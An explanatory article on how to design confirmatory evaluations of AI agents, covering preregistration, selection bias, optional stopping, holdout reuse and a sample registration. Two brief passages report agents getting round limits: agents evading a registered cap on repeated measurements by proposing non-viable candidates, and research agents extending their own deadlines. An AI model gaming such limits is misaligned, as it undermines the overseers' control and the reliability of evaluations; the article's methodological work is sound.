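# Confirmatory and development-only evaluations of AI agents: preregistration, statistical power and the decision to proceed

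## What separates a development run from a confirmatory evaluation

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for example by opening files, running commands, searching the web and responding to the results. Developers evaluate an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. Most of the time they do this to decide what to change next in the agent or the test, and such an evaluation is called a development run. Sometimes they want to settle a question, such as whether a new version beats the old one on tasks that neither has met. If they use fresh data and fix the design and analysis beforehand, this is a confirmatory evaluation. Both use the same software and often the same kind of task, so a team can easily do a development run and report the result as confirmatory.

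### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent's scaffold is the software around the model: the code that calls the model in a loop, the prompts that instruct it and the tools it may use. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the scaffold and the model together. A team that rewrites the scaffold is therefore testing a new agent, even if the model stays the same. Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) summarise existing definitions, which treat a system as more agentic when it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or lets the model direct the course of the program.

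The test harness is separate software that sets up each task in a clean environment, starts the agent, records what it does and scores the result. In a typical coding task, the agent receives a bug report from a public code repository, and the harness scores its repair by running tests the agent could not see. One attempt by one agent at one task is an episode. These terms vary between sources. Anthropic calls an episode a "trial", the scaffold an "agent harness" and the test harness an "evaluation harness", while *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, uses "harness" alone to mean the scaffold.

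A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may solve a task in one episode and fail it in the next. The agent's success rate on a task is the share of episodes in which it solves the task, and its success rate on a set of tasks is the average of those rates. An agent that solves one task in all four episodes and another in one of four has a success rate of 62.5% on the pair. Evaluators also report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, or that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, so the choice of summary matters. A team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the summary that makes its agent look best.

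### What the results may change

In a development run, the team may change anything in response to the results, including the prompts, tasks, scoring, hypothesis and analysis. In a confirmatory evaluation, the team has already settled all of these, normally in a preregistration, a dated and unalterable record that it deposits before the data exist. It then uses the results only to decide what to conclude about the hypothesis. A development run may cover thousands of episodes with impeccable statistics, and a confirmatory evaluation may be small, because the distinction does not depend on size or care.

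| | Development run | Confirmatory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To improve the agent or the test, and to find hypotheses worth testing | To answer a question that the team stated in advance |
| Data used | Development tasks, as often as the team likes | Tasks that played no part in development |
| Freedom to alter the design | Complete | None without a record: an amendment before the data it governs, a disclosed deviation otherwise |
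| What the team may claim afterwards | That an idea looks promising and deserves a test | An answer to the registered question, for the kind of tasks and agents in the design |
| What a null result means | A reason to rework or drop the idea, and weak evidence about its true effect | No detected effect; evidence against an effect only if the design could have detected one of that size |

*Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches coding agents, shows the sequence on a small scale. The researchers first worked with 23 development tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of software bugs, then froze the rules for a follow-up on 30 other tasks. The frozen protocol mistakenly specified 30 pairs of task and random seed, although 30 tasks under two seeds make 60. The researchers left the rule unchanged, pointed out the error, and reported all 240 agent runs, including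 those in which the agent did nothing or ran out of time.

The distinction depends on which results the researchers have seen when they set the rules for a run, rather than on when the run was launched. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents that must ground their conclusions in evidence, the confirmatory runs were already queued behind the development pilot when the researchers fixed the smallest effect they would act on. They fixed it before computing any confirmatory result and logged the order as a deviation. The deviation seems harmless, since no confirmatory outcome could have influenced the threshold.

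The order of events in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) is harder to defend. The researchers ran a pilot of an autonomous research system, looked at the result, froze the system and registered five further runs, excluding the pilot from the count. After seeing the results of the first three, they amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed this, and the system had not changed since the pilot. But strictly, a team must record an amendment before it has the data the amendment governs, and these researchers had already seen four results, including the pilot's. Their decision to count the pilot is therefore a deviation from the plan, and the pilot is weaker evidence than a run the plan had included from the start.

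Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls pilot testing legitimate and encouraged. A researcher can legitimately try fifteen wordings of a prompt before settling on one, but readers need to know about all fifteen, because the researcher may have chosen the final wording for producing the expected pattern. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and describes a good set of hard tasks as a hill for the team to climb, which the team does by looking at results and making changes.

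A confirmatory evaluation without prior development can also go badly wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Even a carefully preregistered test before the repairs would mostly have measured the faults in the grader and the tasks.

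Trial runs can expose a flaw in the design. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents spend a limited number of noisy measurements, the researchers registered a cap on how many times an agent could repeat the same measurement. In trial runs, the agents got round the cap by proposing new candidates, most of them non-viable. The researchers withdrew it before the main run, and they state that the analyses they chose after the registered ones do not test any claim. Preregistration addresses the fault of reporting a result from this kind of adjustment as though the team had predicted it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), which had three repetitions per condition and only a draft registration, avoids this fault by labelling its measurements a pilot and exploratory.

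### Where the distinction comes from

The principle is much older than AI agents. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wrote in 1969 that researchers must keep "a clear distinction between exploration and hypothesis testing" (reprinted in In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm*). A hypothesis formed by looking at data already fits those data, so only new data can test it. The FDA, the US drug regulator, adopted similar terms in its 1998 guidance on statistical principles for clinical trials, which has separate entries for confirmatory and exploratory trials.

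Medicine also built the first large public registers. Before then, a trial with an unwelcome result could go unreported, so doctors saw a flattering selection of the evidence. In 1997 the US Congress passed a law requiring a registry, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. The stronger push came from journals. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require registration as a condition of publication, according to the registry's timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. A 2007 law added penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Since 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's statement of research ethics, has required registration before the first subject joins a trial.

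Psychology adopted the practice later, in response to a crisis. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Before collecting data, each replicating team named the key effect, had its protocol reviewed, usually by the original authors as well, and registered it publicly. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 35 of those 97 (36%) produced a significant result when repeated, and the average effect across the replications was about half the original size. A failed replication does not prove the original false, since the replication may have missed a real effect or differed in some condition that matters. But the replications had an average power of 92%, so real effects missed by chance can explain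 only a small part of the gap if the original effects were as large as reported.

Preregistration has spread through psychology. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) distinguish prediction, which tests hypotheses on new observations, from "postdiction", which generates hypotheses from existing ones. They argue that ordinary biases such as hindsight make it hard to keep the two apart without a written record.

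Machine learning had its own safeguard, the held-out test set, which developers do not touch while they build a system. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The benchmarks were also small, typically a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of particular tasks into an agent's scaffold. The agent then leading WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, relied in part on procedures hand-written for those tasks. That suited its developers' purpose, but its score of 35.8% was weak evidence of how well it would perform on websites in general.

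In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines that apply a version of the split to agents. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training. Evaluators improve the agent against a development suite of tasks and take the score from a separate test suite. If a test task fails because of a software bug, or a refusal that a little training would remove, they may fix the problem and run the task again, but a failure stands if the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite suggests that the agent is overfitted to the development tasks. These rules allow more repair during the test than a confirmatory evaluation would, which makes sense for an evaluator mainly worried about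 underestimating a model. METR offered the rules as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

Vaccaro argues that registration matters for AI experiments because they are so cheap and quick to run. Researchers can keep trying models, prompts and settings until something works, and readers of the published paper will see no sign of the earlier attempts. Vaccaro is responding to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of registration when a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds.

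### A running example

Suppose a team has tried 20 variants of a scaffold on 100 development tasks and wants to know whether the highest-scoring one beats the old scaffold by at least 5 percentage points on tasks it has not seen. Five points is the team's smallest effect of interest, meaning that it would keep the old scaffold for any smaller gain. The team cannot answer the question from the score on the 100 tasks, because the best of 20 variants probably leads partly by luck. It needs a sealed task set, which it keeps unused during development and opens only for the confirmatory run.

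Before a confirmatory run, the team has to know whether it is worth making. Power is the probability that the planned test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with the chosen power, usually 80%. *Harness or Model?* cut the repeats per task from three to two for its main comparisons, which moved the planned MDE to about 12 points. A design with that MDE would usually miss a true gain of 5 points. An eligibility gate is a check that a task, an instrument or the whole study must pass before the confirmatory run, using a threshold that the team sets in advance. The go or no-go decision is the choice to launch that run, revise the design or stop, made under a rule stated in advance.

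*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a real project from November 2026 that closely resembles the example. The project tried three times to improve a small coding agent. Each time, it ran several variants and the unchanged agent on 48 screening tasks, selected the best-scoring variant, and fixed a rule for success. It then ran that variant and the unchanged agent once on tasks not used in screening. The three selected variants had beaten the unchanged agent by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points in screening. On the confirmation tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none of the three met the rule for success.

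The third candidate's gain exceeded the 3.45 points that the rule required, but the rule also required that the probability of chance producing a gain that large be at most 0.025, and the analysis gave 0.0405. Nguyen calls the result "not confirmed" and declines to read it as evidence of no effect. According to an estimate in the registration, a run of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half of the time. The project could not run another confirmation on fresh tasks, because it had already used 479 of its 579 validated tasks in experiments and the remaining 100 came from too few repositories.

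## Why a result found during development cannot confirm itself

The team in the running example picked the highest-scoring of its 20 scaffold variants on the 100 development tasks, so that score probably overstates how good the variant is, even if the team was honest and careful.

### The best of twenty noisy scores

Suppose the changes do nothing, so that all 20 variants and the old scaffold have a true success rate of 30%. If each variant runs once on each of the 100 tasks, its score will usually differ from 30%, because it depends on which tasks are in the set and how each episode goes. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the team had picked one variant before seeing any scores, the error in its score would average zero.

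The team picks the variant with the highest score, and a positive error makes a variant more likely to be picked. With two variants, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, or 2.6 points. With 20, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, or 8.6 points, so a winner with a true success rate of 30% would score about 38.6% on average.

This assumes that the errors are independent. But the variants share the same 100 tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. This shared error cannot put one variant ahead of another. If the errors correlate at 0.5, half of their variance is shared, and the expected overstatement is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 6 points. The old scaffold ran on the same tasks, so the winner's apparent gain over it is also about 6 points on average. The team would adopt a new scaffold for a gain of 5 points,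 so even if all 20 variants are worthless, it should expect the best one to look good enough to adopt.

| Variants tried | Overstatement if errors are independent | Overstatement if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

*Expected overstatement of the best score, in percentage points, for equally good variants with a true success rate of 30% on 100 tasks.*

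The overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 400 would halve it.

Usually some variants really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true effects, e the standard deviation of the error specific to each variant, and κ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are variants (1.87 for 20). The winner's expected lead over the average variant is κ√(s² + e²). A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. In the running example with correlated errors, e is 3.2 points. If s were also 3.2 points, the winner would lead the average variant by about 8.6 points, and half of that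 lead would be real.

A significance test on the same scores does not solve the problem. A test at the 5% level passes a single worthless variant, chosen in advance, 5% of the time. With 20 worthless variants and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team had written all 20 variants before running any, it could correct for this by testing each at a stricter level, such as 0.25%. But developers usually write the twelfth variant after seeing how the eleventh failed, and a correction for a fixed list of variants does not cover variants that depend on earlier results.

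Hu and Tang also measured how much selection inflates a score. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. They then compared the final score on those questions with accuracy on 600 questions that were never used for selection. In the preregistered part of the study, the score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. They found the same pattern in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA reported a gain of 6.2 points on school mathematics for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse than the original.

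Hu and Tang used single-answer tasks, such as classifying questions, and did not test agents. Agent runs contain more randomness, and to the extent that it affects each variant separately, Hu and Tang's formula predicts a larger overstatement.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a reported score might show. It might show which candidate did best on the questions used in the search, or how well the candidate chosen by the search procedure will do, on average, on new questions. If there was no search, the score shows both. After a search, the winner's development score shows only the first, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know the second.

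### Stopping, rescoring and reusing the held-out set

Selection can distort a result even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change makes an agent worse by one standard error. It will still look like an improvement about one time in six. If the team keeps the change only in those cases, the measured effect of a kept change will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

A team also selects its result when it uses the data so far to decide when to stop. Suppose it compares two scaffolds in batches of tasks, tests the difference after each batch, and stops once the difference is significant. Each test is another chance for noise to produce a significant difference, and once one appears, the team doesn't run more tasks, which might have shrunk it.

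*AV-AIVAT* (2026), a study of how to evaluate poker-playing agents, measured how often repeated checking produces false claims. It took results from about 71,000 hands, adjusted them so that the true effect was zero, and simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands each. For each entry, a program computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. This procedure produced a false claim for 61% of the entries, with a median stopping point of 59 hands. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a similar failure on leaderboards. With six equally good models and 200 checks, ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with under 4% when there was a single planned check.

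Some wider intervals are designed to remain valid however often someone checks the data. In the poker simulation, one of them excluded zero for only one of the 1,227 false claims. But it needs more data to detect a real effect. When the simulation included a true advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet), the interval detected it in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands. Its guarantee is also only approximate. Used on its own over all 5,000 hands, it gave a false positive in 10% of the entries with no effect. A team can plan for the option to stop early, but it has to choose the method before it looks at the data.

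Changing the scoring after reading transcripts is harder to judge, because the change may be correct. Graders have faults, as the CORE-Bench case showed, and a development run is the right place to find them. But suppose the new scaffold passes 36 of 100 tasks, and the team reads the 64 failures and finds four that the grader should have accepted, raising the score to 40. The team has not looked for wrong answers among the 36 passes, and it may not have read the old scaffold's failures. Even if it applies the repaired grader to both scaffolds, the repairs cover only the faults it found in the new scaffold's failures. Vaccaro lists several choices of this kind in AI experiments, including how to parse answers, whether to retry or exclude refusals, and what counts as a valid response. A researcher can make any of them in good faith after seeing which option gives the expected result.

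A held-out set avoids these problems only as long as its results do not influence development. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled every point at random, and set half of the points aside as a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label in the training half also appeared in the holdout half, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier can be expected to exceed 50% on new data with random labels. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, accuracy on that set was no longer an unbiased estimate of the classifier's performance.

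An algorithm called Thresholdout limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on the training and holdout halves of the data. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the halves agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. After a limited number of these noisy answers, it shuts down. Because each answer reveals so little about the holdout set, the analyst cannot fit the classifier to that set's peculiarities. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

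Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, which is too few for the formal guarantee. With the constants in the theorem, 20 checks accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence would require more than four million held-out tasks, even for an analyst who never overfits. These constants are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues got good results in their experiment with settings that did not meet the proof's requirements. Still, a team with 100 sealed tasks would do better to use them only once. If it tests a variant on them, adjusts it and tests again, the sealed tasks become development tasks. After 20 such rounds, the best score on them is likely to be too high, for much the same reason as the best of 20 development scores.

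Testing once on fresh data removes the bias from an estimate but not the random error. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, the gain was no longer overstated on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### One question, 2,430 designs

The choices that a researcher makes before and during an experiment multiply. Vaccaro illustrates this with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate towards it. The question was whether language models do the same. Vaccaro varied six things:

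- the model (nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families);
- the system prompt (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none);
- the distance of the anchor from a plausible answer (high, medium or low);
- the way the prompt introduced the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidentally);
- the question (five estimation problems);
- the treatment of outliers (include or exclude).

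Together these make 2,430 combinations, and Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each. An index of zero means no effect, a negative index means estimates moved away from the anchor, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general, while another could choose equally defensible settings and report that there is no effect.

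Some of the range may reflect real differences rather than error. Only the treatment of outliers is a choice about analysis. The other five factors change the model or what it is asked, and models may anchor on one question and not on another. Still, the simulation shows that a general claim based on a few chosen combinations can be badly wrong. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models really show anchoring.

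The simulation is also weak evidence of how much agent benchmark results vary. Its models gave numerical estimates rather than working through long tasks with tools, and a standard benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring, which removes many of the choices. Agent developers still choose the model, the prompts, the tools, the token budget, the number of retries and sometimes which subset of tasks to report. The simulation is a reason to disclose those choices, but it doesn't estimate how much they change a coding agent's score.

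### What happens to searched results on fresh data

Some results found by searching are real, and testing them on fresh data can show which. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) had a coding agent search for better rules for combining 23 individual forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent could edit one script, while a fixed program scored each version on data up to 2016 and a log recorded every attempt. The agent made 661 attempts across three separate searches. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and the protocol allowed only one scoring of the final rules on that data.

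On the data used for the search, the three final rules had forecast errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the later data, the first two rules' errors were still smaller than the simple average's, by 5.5% and 19%. The third rule's errors were 9% larger, although it had done better than the first rule during the search. Its last refinement, which blended in a second forecasting method, had reduced its errors on the search data but increased them on the later data.

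Two of the three rules therefore survived, but the evidence for them is modest, and Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof. The later period has only 36 quarters, and neither surviving rule beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin. The agent's language model might also have been trained on information about those years, so the later data may not have been entirely new to it.

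Studies of automatically improved agents also find that part of a gain carries over to unseen tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) compared two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a coding agent's scaffold. The methods could use 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked collection of software bugs, and the researchers kept the other 450 for evaluation. An earlier method gained 9.0 points on the 50 tasks and 3.1 on the 450, while the new method gained 12.0 and 8.8. Adding one component to an early version of the new method raised its score on the 50 tasks from 62% to 66% but lowered its score on the unseen tasks from 58.4% to 55.8%, so a team that saw only the 50-task scores would have counted the component as an improvement.

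In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier of these methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that its improvements generalised poorly to tasks outside the search. Even on the tasks used for the search, the agent solved 69.7% on a single attempt with the rewritten scaffold, compared with 67.6% with the original. Over five attempts, it solved 79.0% with the rewritten scaffold and 82.0% with the original. Most of the apparent improvement came from trying each task several times.

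A team can also rerun the same tasks with fresh random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run, which is a useful but different check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent that handles airline bookings. It added "gates", short pieces of code that inspect each change the agent proposes and block it if it breaks the airline's rules, such as a cancellation the rules do not allow. With five runs on each of 50 tasks, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points. With 15 new seeds per task, the gain was 12.3 points.

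The close agreement is good evidence that the first result was not due to a lucky set of runs. But the 95% confidence interval hardly changed, running from 4.0 to 21.2 points in the first experiment and from 4.1 to 21.3 in the second, which had three times as many episodes. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling tasks, and both experiments used the same 50 tasks. Running more episodes measures the gain on those tasks more precisely, but adds little information about how much the gain would vary with a different set of tasks.

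New seeds also cannot reveal overfitting to the tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's rules but chose and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and they acknowledge that testing frozen gates on unseen tasks would be cleaner. They have some evidence against overfitting, because the gate responsible for most of the gain blocked 161 actions, none of which was part of the correct solution. The choice of tasks can still greatly affect the measured gain. In the same run, the gain was 30 points on eight tasks selected because they had many of the errors that the gates prevent.

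The team in the running example could rerun its winning variant on the 100 development tasks with new seeds. This would remove the part of the lead that came from lucky episodes. But if the scaffold contained hints that happened to fit ten of those tasks, the variant would keep its advantage on them under every seed. The team has to run the variant on the sealed set to find out whether it is better on other tasks.

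## What a registration for an agent evaluation fixes in advance

A registration settles how a team will handle doubtful results before it sees them. Even a team with one promising scaffold and a set of sealed tasks may find that some episodes ran out of time, that the model provider's server failed during others, and that the grader rejected an answer that looks right. If the team decides how to treat these cases after seeing which scaffold would benefit, the sealed tasks protect it much less than it supposes. Researchers and government bodies have published several guides to planning AI evaluations, but only some require a registration.

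### Which protocols require registration

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most complete procedure. It has 18 steps in six phases, and its structure follows a long-established procedure for data-mining projects.

1. **Goals.** The evaluators state the purpose of the project, then the system under test and the criteria for success, and then take stock of their resources, constraints and risks.
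2. **Design.** They survey the available methods, choose one and justify the choice, and specify the analysis.
3. **Plan.** They write a project plan, circulate it for comment and deposit it in a time-stamped repository. This deposit is the registration.
4. **Data collection.** They check the set-up with sample runs and pilots, collect the full data, and clean them.
5. **Analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and test its assumptions.
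6. **Conclusions.** They draw conclusions, review what worked, decide what to do next, and complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation.

The registration can be private or public. Carro and colleagues consider the deposits at the ends of phases 3 and 6 the desirable minimum. They wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams that don't have their own evaluation procedure.

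The order of the protocol's steps causes two problems for a confirmatory evaluation. The pilots come after registration, so the plan may need changing as soon as they run. In phase 5, the evaluators may also adjust the analysis plan if they notice unexpected patterns while exploring the data. They have to document the change, but an analysis adjusted to fit the data no longer tests a prediction. A team that wants a confirmatory result should finish its pilots before it registers and label anything it changes in phase 5 as exploratory. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so these cases provide little evidence of how it works for a team that follows it from the start.

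Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as the anchoring simulation, also requires registration. Its fields are more specific than *PREP-Eval*'s, and the researcher must attest that data collection has not begun. Using the template is voluntary, but Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funders to encourage or require preregistration for such experiments.

Government bodies have mostly asked for good records rather than preregistration. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. Preregistration appears only in the glossary, which calls it best practice and defines it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even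 draft reports of the results, before the evaluators start setting up the model for testing. The main text asks evaluators to record every change to prompts and settings, and to keep the data they tune on separate from the data they report. The guidance excludes evaluations of agents from its scope, although the Network thinks many of the practices apply to them.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a checklist for elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model by changing its prompts, tools and scaffold. Researchers following it establish a suitable baseline, identify the type of analysis and run a pilot, and they report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. The institute's summary of the checklist does not mention registration, but according to Carro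 and colleagues, the institute said in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations, partly to speed them up.

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, the draft covers language models and agents, and its practices run from setting objectives to reporting results. Adoption is voluntary, so the draft obliges nobody to register an evaluation. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version appears to have replaced the draft by early December. The document that NIST released for comment in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, has a different subject, how much AI helps people to do things. ("SI", for super intelligence, is NIST's current term for AI.)

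### The agent and its limits

A registration should identify the model by its exact version, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If the team tested the old scaffold in October and the new one in November, an update to the model could look like an improvement in the scaffold. For a model with downloadable weights, Vaccaro asks registrations to include a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file) and to state any quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The Network also asks for the name of the company that serves the model, because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It is still safer to alternate the two scaffolds during the run, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

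The registration also needs to fix the scaffold in advance. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A team that keeps improving its new scaffold but not the old one can therefore produce a large difference that has little to do with the idea being tested. Fixing the code of both scaffolds prevents further changes during the run, but it does not correct for a baseline that the team neglected earlier. The registration also needs to include the prompts verbatim, because a paraphrase leaves the team free to reword them later, and small changes in wording or format can change a model's behaviour.

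The plan should set token and time limits, because they affect what an agent can do. Vaccaro lists extra "thinking room" for the favoured condition among the ways to get an expected result. The plan should also specify who tracks the time. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, each research agent had 12 hours to produce a draft. In three of the five runs, after the software automatically condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took all times from separate records. Extensions of this size are trivial with a 12-hour limit, but they would matter on tasks limited to a few minutes.

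Retries can have a much larger effect. An agent that solves 30% of tasks on one attempt will solve 51% if the harness reruns every failure once and the attempts are independent. A team can favor one scaffold this way without meaning to. If it reads the new scaffold's failures more closely than the other's, it will find more timeouts and server errors there, and each will seem to justify a rerun. The registration should list the faults that justify a rerun and use the same list for both scaffolds.

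### The tasks and the scoring

The plan identifies the tasks before anyone runs them, which stops the team from dropping those that turn out badly. The Network recommends using two to five of the available items for manual exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. They suit large question sets better than agent benchmarks, because a benchmark with 100 tasks would have only 20 to 30 left for the final evaluation.

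The grader can be a program or another language model. Registering the code version is enough for a program, but for a model Vaccaro asks for the version, the grading prompt, and the way the researchers will handle refusals and disagreements. A registration with all these details can still leave a choice open. In the five autonomous runs, the researchers fixed the prompt, output format and scripts before sending the finished papers to two AI reviewers, but they did not fix the file format of the papers. One reviewer, Gemini 4 Argon, first read the text sources. After seeing its reviews, the researchers decided that both reviewers should read the PDFs, the published form, and made those reviews the main result. They disclosed the order of events and published both sets of reviews, so readers can judge whether the change mattered.

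Exclusion rules alone can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose the new scaffold solves 45 of 100 tasks and runs out of time on ten others. Its success rate is 45% if timeouts count as failures and 50% if the team excludes them, and that five-point difference is as large as the smallest effect the team cares about. Either rule may be reasonable, depending on whether users would wait longer, but the team can't choose between them once it knows the numbers. The same applies to rules for malformed answers and refusals.

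### The analysis and the verdict

The primary outcome is the one measure used to reach the verdict. Naming it in advance stops the team from choosing the most flattering summary later. The team may register other measures, such as the cost per solved task, as secondary. The plan must also specify the statistical test or the method for computing a confidence interval, including whether the calculation treats tasks or episodes as the independent units. Treating repeated episodes on the same task as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

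A verdict rule translates every possible result into a conclusion. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player. It was a tiny controller, not a language model, but they planned its evaluation more strictly than most agent studies. They asked whether the model would shoot more accurately after retraining on situations from its own games, and they registered three verdicts:

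- failure, if the 95% interval for the improvement reached zero or below;
- strong success, if the model improved, its decisions cost it at most 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with the scripted player's, and this loss was clearly smaller than the loss from slow responses;
- partial success, for every other outcome.

On new games, the retrained model's accuracy rose by 2.6 points on one computer and 3.1 on another, and both intervals excluded zero. But the remaining loss was above 2 points, so the registered rule classed the result as a partial success. Without the rule, the researchers could easily have presented the same figures as a plain success. The bar for partial success was low, since any improvement distinguishable from zero would have met it, but readers can see that from the rule.

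The stopping rule sets when data collection ends and how many times the data will be analysed. For the five autonomous runs, the researchers registered that they would report every run whose start message they sent, and would not exclude or repeat a run after seeing its result. This rules out an easy form of selection, in which researchers relabel a disappointing run as a "test" and leave it out of the count.

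The history of pilots shows readers how much searching came before the confirmatory run, though it fixes nothing about the run itself. Vaccaro asks how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A reader who knows that the new scaffold was the best of 20 will discount its development score and be less surprised if the confirmatory result is much smaller.

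### A sample registration

For the team comparing its new scaffold with its old one, the whole document could be quite short.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does scaffold B, the best of 20 variants, beat scaffold A, the one now in use, by at least 5 percentage points on unseen tasks? |
| Model | One dated version from one provider, at medium reasoning effort, for both scaffolds |
| Scaffolds and prompts | Hashes of the code for A and B, with the full text of every prompt attached |
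| Limits | 2 million tokens and 60 minutes per episode; the test harness keeps the clock |
| Retries | One rerun if the harness logs a server or container fault; none after a wrong answer, refusal or timeout |
| Tasks | Every task in the sealed set (hash attached); no variant has run on any of them |
| Episodes | A and B alternate, with equally many episodes per task. The team enters the numbers of tasks and episodes from its power calculation before depositing this document |
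| Grader | The hidden tests, at a stated version. If the team later finds a fault, it regrades both scaffolds and reports the new figures as secondary |
| Exclusions | Refusals, crashes of the agent and timeouts count as failures. A task drops out, for both scaffolds, only if its reference solution fails the hidden tests |
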